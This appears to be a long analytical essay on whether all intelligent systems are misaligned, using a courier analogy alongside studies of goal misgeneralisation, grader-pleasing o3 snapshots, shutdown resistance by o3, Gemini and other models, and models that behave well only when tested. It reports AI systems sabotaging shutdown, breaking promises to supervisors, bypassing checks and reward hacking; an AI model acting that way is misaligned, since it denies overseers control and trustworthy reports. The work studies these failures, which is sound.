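There are other possible explanations. A warning about legal fines may just be more persuasive than a complaint about slow code. Some comments looked like official company notices, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that the company had changed its mind. In one version of the experiment, violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok rose even without comments. An AI judge found no sign that these violations were deliberate, and Saebo and colleagues suspect that the models were failing to follow the instruction rather than rejecting it.

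### Losing the plan or losing its object

A courier can forget that she has a delivery to make, or remember the delivery but lose track of which box to deliver. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) calls these *commitment drift* and *binding drift*. Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code, not the language model, stored the plan and kept each goal linked to its object. Arjmandi could switch off either function separately.

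Without the stored plan, the agent's abandonment score rose from 0 to 1, the maximum, while its score for acting on the wrong object stayed at 0. Removing the links between goals and objects changed neither score, because other code still aimed the agent's actions. The experiment therefore produced abandonment without wrong-object errors, but did not produce wrong-object errors without abandonment. Each condition had only three runs, all on one game, and one of the three runs without the plan produced no abandonment score. The agent never completed a level in 52 runs.

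The jump from 0 to 1 is less dramatic than it sounds, because the score compares the agent's moves with the plan the complete system would have made. Without the store, the agent never sees that plan and could hardly follow it except by coincidence. The result therefore shows how much the agent relied on code to hold its plan. Losing that plan is closer to losing information than to changing goals. Distinguishing forgetting from confusion still helps in choosing a repair, since a reminder helps a courier who has forgotten the delivery, but one who has confused the boxes needs them labeled.

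### Does everything that lasts drift?

Some writers treat drift as practically inevitable. *Measuring What Persists* claims that an agent with a particular character will gradually lose it over a long session, and Arjmandi calls goal abandonment "a failure every long-horizon agent suffers". Sociologists have long described a similar process in organisations, which they call goal displacement. Concluding from this that every long-lived system is misaligned requires assuming that everything that lasts drifts and that whatever has drifted is misaligned.

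A statistical argument supports the first step. Suppose a goal moves randomly up or down a scale each month, typically by 1 unit. The moves partly cancel out, but the goal's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, reaching 10 units after 100 months and 100 units after 10,000 months. Given enough time, the goal will probably end up far from where it began.

Drift levels off if something regularly pulls the goal back. If a monthly review removes a tenth of the accumulated distance before each new random move, the typical distance settles at about 2.3 units, however long the system lasts. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* similarly recommends regularly checking an agent's changing memory against a permanent record. A system with good correction may never return exactly to its starting point, but the remaining drift can be too small to matter much,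 as when a courier who would once have accepted a 60-minute delay would now accept 58.

The experiments don't support the stronger claim either. Most of the newer models held to the profit goal for 30 rounds under pressure, and few of the survey characters changed after their first conversations. These tests were short compared with the work that agents now do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes much longer ones, in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered, but capable models made a profit in most runs. The collapses varied widely between runs rather than following a smooth decline, so they are poor evidence that goals gradually weaken.

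The inference from drift to misalignment is even weaker. It assumes that the system started out aligned, that it then moved away from the reference aim, and that this aim didn't change. But the courier who stopped selling vaccines moved closer to the office's aim, and the models that ignored a user's change of mind would have done better to change their goal when the user did.

Someone could rescue the argument by using the system's original goal as the reference aim. Every lasting change of goal would then count as misalignment, including a smoker's decision to quit. But they would also have to explain why the original goal should be the standard, and Beck found no reason for this in the case of the young Russian.

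## Divergent goals: competent pursuit of something else

The courier who sells the vaccines in the next town has not made a mistake. She knows the roads and keeps the doses cold because she couldn't sell spoiled ones. She hasn't drifted either, and may have planned the theft before she applied for the job.

A system has a divergent goal, in the strict sense, if

- it has a goal in some sense that an observer can test,
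- the goal differs from the reference aim,
- it pursues the goal competently in a range of situations, and
- better information or greater skill would not close the gap.

A map would have helped the courier who drove up a closed road, but it would only help the thief sell more vaccines. "Information" here means something an observer could tell the system as it stands. Retraining a machine, like reforming a thief, may change its goal, so a gap that closes only after retraining can still come from a divergent goal.

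### What counts as having a goal

Researchers usually ascribe goals to a system without requiring it to have conscious desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ascribe a goal to a system if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or want anything. But several goals can fit the same behaviour, so a useful test needs situations in which those goals would lead to different actions.

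Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on the difference between a program with a goal and one without. They recorded a program's path τ through a small grid and calculated how likely the path would be if the program were an "agent" heading for some square:

P(τ if agent) = sum over all goals R of P(τ if the goal is R) × P(R)

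The researchers compared the probability that a program's path came from an "agent", which pursues a goal, with the probability that it came from a "device", which reacts to each position in a fixed way and has no goal. One program reliably walked to where its target had been during training, even after the target had moved. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that this program was an agent. Another program had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a new place, and the probability that it was an agent was about 7%. Both programs missed the target, but only the first was pursuing a different goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so for their main experiments the researchers watched what the agents did.

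### The keys and the chests

In one of those experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze containing keys and chests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Walking over a key added it to the agent's inventory. Reaching a chest with a key opened the chest and used up the key. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, which was what its designers wanted it to do.

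The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, for example, the shortage of keys limits the agent to opening five chests. An agent that pursues keys and opens chests on the way will do about as well as one that pursues chests. Keys also turn up more often than rewards, so collecting keys is probably easier to learn.

The researchers then reversed the ratio, so that a maze might have ten keys and five chests. Half the keys were now useless, but the agent still collected all of them before opening the last chest. The detour for the extra keys earned it nothing and delayed the reward for that chest. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held.

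In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. A faulty reward can't explain the failure, because the reward was correct throughout.

The agent fits the strict definition fairly well. Collecting keys explains most of what it did, and being better at mazes would only have helped it reach the useless keys sooner. Its trips to the inventory look more like the result of a false belief, since there was no key there to collect. It is harder to say whether better information would have helped, because there was no way to tell this agent anything.

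Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did have the relevant information. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learned to follow an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe its own reward falling, but it kept following the bot competently and ended up with a large negative score. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and scored about zero.

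Even when an agent clearly has a goal, it can be hard to say which. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether it was heading for the wall there or just heading right, they made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got that far. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different goals, so "the agent's goal" here can only mean the one its actions served.

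Sometimes the reference aim is unclear. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a divergent goal only if the designers cared about lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with both aims.

More varied training often helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go after the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports promising results from training designed to limit how far an agent falls short in its worst situations, but the technique does not yet prevent the problem in every case.

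### Language models and their graders

Language models can make the same mistake as the coin agent. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on questions whose correct answer was option A learned to pursue option A instead of the correct answer.

More worryingly, a model may learn to please its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like an obedient one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI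 leadership that insisted on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. A model that serves its developers should follow the leadership's preferences in both cases, while one that serves the grader should follow the grader's.

The researchers tried this on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping that promise and finishing a coding task.

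| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. The grader's influence generally grew during training on trivial matters too, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The model's handling of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, showed little comparable change.

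This is probably the best evidence of a divergent goal in a large language model. In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for its clarity, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, then broke its promise. Reminding it what its developers wanted would hardly have helped.

The result has limits. OpenAI's safety training might have changed the behaviour, and on two of the four main coding tests the rise during training was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but for a model trained to please users, it ranked the grader slightly above users on three of four tests. They also expect reward-seeking to depend on context, so a model that serves the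 grader when it writes code may not do so in ordinary conversation.

If the finding holds up, varied training may not fix this fault as it fixed the coin agent's, because running to the right no longer reliably earns reward once the coin moves, whereas pleasing the grader earns reward in every training environment. Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

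Some divergent goals are less sinister. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a small coding job in which a check stopped Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, from saving its work until it had fixed many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and when asked what somebody else should do, it never recommended leaving the errors. It apparently knew what the user wanted and preferred less work. The paper called this real laziness but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, partly because the model did not try to steer reviewers away from its shortcuts. But the strict definition doesn't require concealment, so openly avoiding work also counts as pursuing a different goal.

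### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine it was running on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs, and it sometimes did so even when told to allow it.

A survival goal could explain o3's behaviour, but *Model Incrimination* argues that alarming behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment, because confusion can produce it too. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away.

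| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance because it counts a model as non-compliant if it first tried to submit its answers or save its work. In the version with a warning, the model explained every failure to comply by its need to finish the task or avoid losing progress. In 89% of these cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the model to an escape-room player who is told that taking the key will end the game and assumes that this is the next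 puzzle.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each clarified version. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, which is 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the two OpenAI models. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified setting.

In Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Stronger and clearer instructions affected the results, but some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Oddly, models obeyed that instruction less often when it came from the system prompt than from the user, even though developers put their standing instructions in the system prompt. DeepMind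 had earlier tried some of Palisade's clearer wordings in its own setup and found them less effective than DeepMind's wordings.

So the exact wording matters a great deal, but ambiguity seems a poor explanation for a rate of 97%. A commenter on DeepMind's analysis asked whether someone taking a maths quiz would try to hide their pen after being told to let anyone who came for it take it.

The two groups disagree less about motive than their results suggest. Palisade's researchers also think the models resist mostly in order to finish the task, and they deny ever claiming that models have a general will to survive. They did find more resistance when they told a model it would never run again, but they suspected the model took this for fiction.

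#### Surviving for the sake of the task

Some critics think DeepMind's explanation describes exactly what they fear. A system can't finish any task once it has been switched off, so capable systems with very different goals may all have reason to resist shutdown, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. They don't need a survival instinct, because each can infer from its goal that staying on is useful. On this view, an instruction that gives shutdown priority fixes only one symptom, and developers can't list every other harmful shortcut in advance.

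A defender of DeepMind's reading replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, the instructions can also include limits, such as always allowing shutdown. A goal that the model keeps across contexts would be much more dangerous, because an instruction might not override it. The critic asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. The defender thought it would not, but only because the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

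The critic is right about the danger, since a machine that disables its off switch to finish math problems is hard to control whatever its motive, but the motive still matters for classifying the case. Gemini's goal of finishing the problems came from the user, and it stopped resisting once the instructions made clear which one took priority. That fits a false belief about what the user wanted. The models that kept interfering with shutdown despite explicit instructions are better candidates for goal misalignment. They may have put too much weight on finishing the task, much like Claude Mythos 5 in its security tests. Even for them, survival would be a means to finishing the task, and none of these experiments gives strong evidence that a model values survival for its own sake.

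*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) looked for such motives more broadly. A model that resists shutdown might care about its own survival, or researchers might have built a situation that would make it do almost anything. Varying the threat while keeping the rest of the situation fixed helps to separate these explanations. The researchers varied 12 features of 11 workplace scenarios, in which an AI could, for example, suppress a message recommending its own removal, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features were "strategic", meaning that they changed what a goal-driven system would gain by misbehaving, and six were not.

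Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Giving the AI a goal multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, as did putting it in conflict with the humans' goals. Telling the AI to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of also had a large effect. A threat to the AI itself was not among the four most influential features, which is some evidence against a strong survival drive.

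UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* concludes from this study that such incidents partly reflect genuine misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious and avoid the word "misaligned" because it implies that different values caused the behaviour. A goal conflict might, for instance, only draw the model's attention to an opportunity. The even split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust the scenarios to get enough to study.

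### From two machines to all of them

According to a philosophical argument published in 2023, ChatGPT and an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, both made by OpenAI, failed to pursue their designers' goals. Because the two systems were built for different jobs and trained in different ways, the argument goes, misalignment does not depend on any one architecture or training method, and machine learning produces some degree of it by default.

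The boat is a good example of a divergent goal. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a place where it could circle, crash and hit targets indefinitely. It never finished the race, but it scored more than it could have by racing properly. Better steering would only have made it better at circling. Unlike the keys agent, it was pursuing exactly what its reward measured, but the reward was badly chosen. The main doubt is whether it would have sought points on an unfamiliar course. If it had only memorised a profitable loop, it would be closer to a device than an agent.

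ChatGPT's false statements are much weaker evidence of divergent goals. For example, the early version stated that 47 is larger than 64. According to the argument, this was not a lack of ability, because language models often do better when a user tells them to reason step by step, which suggests that they already had the knowledge. But the Welsh bus driver also had the knowledge he needed, and he made an execution error. Here, too, a better prompt narrows the gap between the models' knowledge and their answers. Even on this argument, more capable models may make fewer such errors.

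If a model knew the truth but told its human raters what they wrongly believed, more knowledge would not make it more honest, and might make it better at guessing what the raters wanted to hear. Researchers could look for this with a test like Højmark and colleagues', but false answers alone don't show it.

Users also got ChatGPT to make racist remarks by asking it to pretend. It was clearly able to refrain, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. But it was doing what its user asked, and the pretence may have led it to misjudge what OpenAI allowed. Or it may have given OpenAI's wishes too little weight compared with the user's. The examples don't show which of these happened, or that ChatGPT pursued offensive speech across a range of situations.

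Only the boat is still a clear example, and one agent trained by reinforcement learning cannot show that training methods make no difference. Other cases give that conclusion some support. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, an older language model, ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asked for each number before answering. Given 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question, without any reinforcement learning. But Gopher, like the others, is a neural network. According to the 2023 argument, a mismatch could arise in any system that has goals. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that every system has one.

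These systems were also chosen as examples because they went wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often training succeeds. Shah and colleagues' experiments include some successes. In one game, agents collected apples and picked up shields to protect themselves against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had also experienced the period without monsters. In games of 200 steps, they went back to collecting apples and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of that length.

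## How the five causes can be told apart

An agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone may have come to want shields, or it may want only apples and expect the monsters to come back. Both explanations fit what it does. Similarly, a courier who spoils her load on a blocked mountain road may not have heard about the landslide, or she may be working for a rival.

### One behaviour, many goals

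Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty affects all behaviour. They divide an agent into a *reward function* R, which scores actions by what the agent wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. An observer who knows the agent's *policy* π, meaning what it does in every situation, then has to solve

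p(R) = π

for both p and R. Any R at all will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless.

Suppose the courier always takes the mountain road. Let R give 1 point to whatever she actually does and 0 to anything else. At least three different agents would behave exactly as she does:

- an agent that wants R and always picks the action with the highest score,
- an agent that wants the opposite, −R, and always picks the action with the lowest score, and
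- an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule to take the mountain road.

Someone helping these agents get what they want should clear the road for the one that wants R and block it for the one that wants −R. Neither choice matters to the one that wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who assumes nothing about how rational an agent is can't rule out serious harm. Whatever the helper does, for some possible preferences the result falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

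Watching the agent for longer doesn't solve this, because the observer in the proof already knows the policy perfectly, including what the agent would do in any experiment. So experiments can separate goals from errors only if the experimenter also assumes something about how the agent works.

The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is probably not the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. The three odd agents do well on this measure, because each adds only a few instructions to a bare description of the behaviour. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

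Critics reply that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics. Someone could "explain" the universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists every event, yet physicists still prefer simple laws. The critics also point out that a sensible account of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann support their claim that sensible accounts are too long mostly with qualitative arguments, and these are reasonable objections to it. They are a weaker defence of simplicity in the case of the agent that wants −R, since an instruction to pick the lowest score is about as short as one to pick the highest.

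People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### Davidson's charity and Fodor's fox

The philosopher Donald Davidson, who examined a closely related problem, explained an action by pairing a belief with a desire. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes his idealised case of a listener who knows nothing of a speaker's language or beliefs. The listener needs to know the speaker's beliefs to work out what the words mean, and needs to know what the words mean to work out the beliefs.

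Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The listener assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about plain facts, and revises this assumption as more evidence comes in. If the speaker makes the same sound whenever a rabbit appears, the sound is probably about rabbits.

Charity is the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say people need, and it rules out interpreting an agent as failing perfectly at everything it wants. But it can support conflicting conclusions about a single case. If we are charitable about the courier's beliefs, we will suppose that she knew about the landslide and is therefore a saboteur, but if we are charitable about her goals, we will suppose that she didn't know. We would have to look at much more of her conduct to decide which assumption to give up.

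Jerry Fodor gave a similar puzzle its best-known form, the *disjunction problem*. Suppose someone sees a fox in poor light and thinks "dog". The thought seems mistaken, but if foxes in poor light regularly produce it, it may mean "dog or fox" and so be correct. The agent that was trained to reach a yellow line, and then chose a yellow gem over a red line, raises the same question. It may have mistaken the gem for its target or correctly pursued something yellow.

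Looking back at the training doesn't settle what a system learned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, a pupil who calls a fox a dog just after finishing a course on dogs would also have done so just before the course ended. The teacher's intention to teach "dog" doesn't show what the pupil learned. Similarly, designers' intentions can supply the reference aim for a machine, but they don't show what goal the machine acquired.

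Fodor's answer is that foxes trigger the thought "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still trigger it. Critics have found cases that this doesn't handle. For example, before anyone could distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, both triggered the thought "jade", and neither link was more basic than the other. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Still, Fodor's idea suggests a useful experiment, teaching the pupil to tell foxes from dogs. A pupil who meant "dog" will then withdraw the earlier judgement about the fox, while one who meant "dog or fox" will stand by it.

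### Four interventions

The health office could run similar experiments on its couriers. It could tell each one what her current plan would lead to, give her more practice and time, or offer her a safe road that takes ten minutes longer. It could also compare how she handles trips now with records of similar trips from her first week.

| Courier | Correct her information | Add skill or time | Offer a harmless route at a small cost | Compare with her first week |
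|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought a closed road was open (false belief) | Takes another road | Still sets off up the closed road | Declines unless she has doubts about her own road | Same choice, given the same information |
| Took a wrong turn (execution error) | No change, since she knew the way | Makes fewer wrong turns | Accepts if she knows that she gets lost easily | Same plan, perhaps with different slips |
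| Wrecked a bridge (side effect) | Avoids the bridge if she cares about it, but not otherwise | Still crosses the bridge | Accepts if she knows the danger and cares about the bridge | Same choice |
| Came to care only about speed (drift) | Still leaves the cool box behind | Arrives earlier, still without the cool box | Refuses, because it costs her ten minutes | Used to carry the cool box |
| Was selling the vaccines (divergent goal) | Still sells them | Sells more of them | Refuses, because it doesn't lead to her buyers | Was already selling them |

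These predictions depend on the office's normative assumption that each courier acts fairly sensibly on her beliefs and keeps the same goal while the office changes something else.

No single column separates all five couriers. Better information changes the route of the courier who thought the road was open, but the one who took a wrong turn needs practice instead. The courier who cares only about speed and the one who sells vaccines both persist in the first three columns. Only the comparison with the first week shows which of them has drifted, so an office that kept no records might never find out.

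The office also has to watch what the couriers choose, not just whether the vaccines arrive. With an extra hour, the courier on the closed road could turn round and still reach the village by noon. There would then be no gap between aim and outcome, even though her belief about the road was just as false when she set out.

Another difficulty is that an intervention can change more than the office intended. A courier who receives a message about the landslide also learns that somebody is paying attention. If she is a thief, she might deliver honestly for a day, and the office would conclude that she had only been misinformed.

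Some of the experiments on AI systems described earlier were interventions of this kind. Clearer instructions stopped some models from resisting shutdown, but not others. Signs that a target was real made Claude Mythos 5 voice more doubt but did not make it hold back.

Investigators who arrive after an incident often can't intervene. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which uses public reports to look for AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims, discusses a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent might have an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it might have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The study uses an AI classifier instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the resulting count depends on the rule as well as on how the agents behave. According to the paper, ordinary error is likely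 to become a less plausible explanation of some behaviour as models grow more capable.

### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues ran a careful version of the first intervention on snapshots of OpenAI's o3. They gave copies of each snapshot opposite beliefs about what its grader would reward, and the gap between the copies' behaviour grew during training.

The researchers needed opposite beliefs because changing one belief at a time had failed. In early trials, they told models what a single authority wanted, and the models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority they chose, even in models trained to please a particular one. The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style.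 Similarly, obeying a grader can look like serving users, since a helpful model might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Once the researchers gave the grader and the users opposite preferences, the model could no longer satisfy both.

The researchers could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. When they did try prompts, one model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its answer only looked loyal to users. They therefore used invented documents instead. These described only what each authority wanted and never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

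The method also gave sensible results on two models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research had rewarded both models for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In a test of coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

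But changing exactly one belief is difficult. In the test about keeping a promise to a supervisor, both sets of documents made the early snapshot of o3 break its promise less often than before, probably because both discussed honesty at length. A model that shows no gap is also hard to interpret, since it may not care about the grader or may have failed to recall the documents during the task. The evidence that the gap grows during training comes from a single run.

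The method doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader, either. The model might value approval for its own sake, or want it only so that nobody modifies the model. An experimenter could try to tell these apart by making the model believe that the grader still assigns scores but that nobody will ever use them. If the model wanted approval only to avoid being modified, it should lose interest in approval.

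### Deception and confusion

Young (2025) tries to define the differences mathematically in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*. Young imagines two AI systems, Alpha and Beta, whose owners each ask for a natural garden of native plants. Alpha sincerely thinks that imported tulips in perfect hexagons are beautiful, and proudly explains this to its owner. Beta knows what its owner wants but would rather grow plain grass, which takes less effort. It plants native flowers whenever the owner visits and goes back to grass afterwards.

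Young describes the difference using *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In confusion like Alpha's, the owner's intended goal and the system's actual goal have little mutual information. In deception like Beta's, the mutual information between the system's behaviour and its actual goal is much lower when someone is watching.

Suppose half of a large group of gardeners want flowers and half want grass. If they all plant what they want, a visitor can tell each gardener's goal from the garden, which is one bit of information. If those who want grass plant flowers during every visit, all the gardens look the same and visitors learn nothing about the gardeners' goals. Between visits, each garden still contains that one bit.

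The measure of deception captures something important, but the measure of confusion can't separate a perfectly aligned gardener from a perfectly contrary one. It uses mutual information, which measures how closely two goals are connected, not whether they agree. Suppose each owner is equally likely to want a wild garden or a formal one, and the gardener always wants the opposite. Knowing either one's goal is enough to work out the other's, so the two goals share one full bit of information, exactly as they would if they always matched.

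"Confusion" also covers several of the causes in this report. Alpha might be wrong about the owner's taste, its own idea of beauty might have changed, or it might have preferred tulips from the start. Young suggests clearer communication or more varied training data could help. Clearer communication should be enough if Alpha is only wrong about the owner's taste, but Alpha may need retraining if it wants tulips for their own sake.

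Young acknowledges that nobody can measure a system's actual goal directly, and that the two failures can look identical to an observer. The paper proposes, but does not run, an experiment in which an agent earns points for ordinary items during evaluation and more points for secret items at other times. An agent that learned to switch between the two kinds of item would show the pattern Young associates with deception. But it would also be collecting whatever earned points in each setting, so it need not have a hidden goal.

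### Where the tests fail

Beta's method would defeat every column of the couriers' table, because a thief who knows when the office is testing her can respond to each intervention exactly as an honest courier would. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. No way of scoring a test can distinguish two systems that would produce the same results, with the same probabilities, on everything the test records. Real tests are finite, so a system that can detect signs of testing may pass them all and still behave differently elsewhere.

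To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt signalled one only indirectly. A system may also pass a test without any plan to deceive, because it has overlearned the test's usual format, and the two cases look the same within the test.

Tests can still be useful despite this result. Catching a thief selling vaccines during a test is still evidence against her, though good behaviour is weaker evidence if she might have known about the test. Santos-Grueiro concludes that investigators need more than a system's inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside it.

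The tests are also less reliable when an agent's beliefs and desires shape each other. Davidson allowed that a desire can cause a belief without being a reason for it. A courier who badly wants to finish early may accept one correction and then find another excuse, as Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did. The office would have to correct her several times and see whether each new mistake also favoured an early finish.

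Beliefs can turn into desires too. Suppose a courier hurries because her manager wrongly told her that the vaccines spoil within an hour. After some years, she may value speed for its own sake. Telling her the truth in the first week would have changed how she drove, but telling her years later might not.

Finally, some systems may have no settled goal. A model's goal may vary with the situation, as Højmark and colleagues expect of reward-seeking. People's goals are not perfectly settled either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. If a courier's priorities depend on who spoke to her last, the same intervention may produce a different result each time the office tries it, and she will not fit any row of the table.

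### Do the categories blur, or only our view of them?

Davidson thought the problem was more than ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared it to measuring temperature: Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same object without disagreeing about how hot it is. Similarly, two interpreters could explain a person's conduct with different combinations of beliefs and desires, and both could capture the whole pattern.

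This seems right about explanations that agree on everything an agent would ever do. A golfer who wants a terrible score but would play brilliantly in every possible situation hardly differs from a good golfer. Even here, the agent's inner workings might give a reason to prefer one explanation. Many chess programs have separate code for scoring positions and searching for moves, and a programmer can read it to see which scores the search is designed to raise. Trained networks don't always divide so neatly. In the coin-seeking agent described earlier, the part that estimated reward and the part that chose actions had learned different goals.

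But most of the couriers would act differently from one another in some situation. The misinformed courier would turn back if she heard about the landslide, and the bribed one would not. That difference exists now, even if nobody ever tells them about the landslide. If the office can't tell them apart, it lacks information about a real difference between them. The same is true of Santos-Grueiro's systems that behave alike in a test and differently outside it.

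The categories themselves blur when what a system wants has become mixed with what it believes, or when it has no stable goal. With more evidence, investigators could describe the mixture better, but they might never be justified in assigning the case to one category. They could still measure how much of the gap closes when the system has better information, and how much remains when it also has the skill and an easy way to avoid harm.

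Saying that a system has the wrong goal therefore partly means predicting that it would keep missing the reference aim under those conditions. Anyone who says this of all intelligent systems predicts it for every one of them, and existing gaps between aims and outcomes are not enough to confirm that prediction.

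## Trivial and substantive readings of the claim

Not everyone who says that all intelligent systems are misaligned is predicting that every system would keep missing its aim under good conditions. Some mean something much weaker, and some mean something that no observation could count against. The meaning depends on four choices:

- The reference aim: the speaker may name it before looking at the system, or pick one afterwards.
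- The cause: any aim-outcome gap may count, or only one that comes from the system's goals.
- The size: any difference may count, or only one that leads to serious harm.
- The range: the claim may cover every system that could exist, or only the kinds that usually arise.

| Reference aim | Cause | Size | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any aim, picked afterwards | Any | Any | All possible systems | Trivially true, because someone could always want something else |
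| The goal the system is now pursuing | Goals only | Any | All possible systems | False by definition |
| Named in advance | Any | Any | Usual systems | Almost certainly true, but shows nothing about goals |
| Named in advance | Goals only | Any | All possible systems | False if even one possible system has exactly the right goal |
| Named in advance | Goals only | Any | Usual systems | Could be false, but may hardly matter if true |
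| Named in advance | Goals only | Serious | Usual systems | Could be false, and would matter if true |

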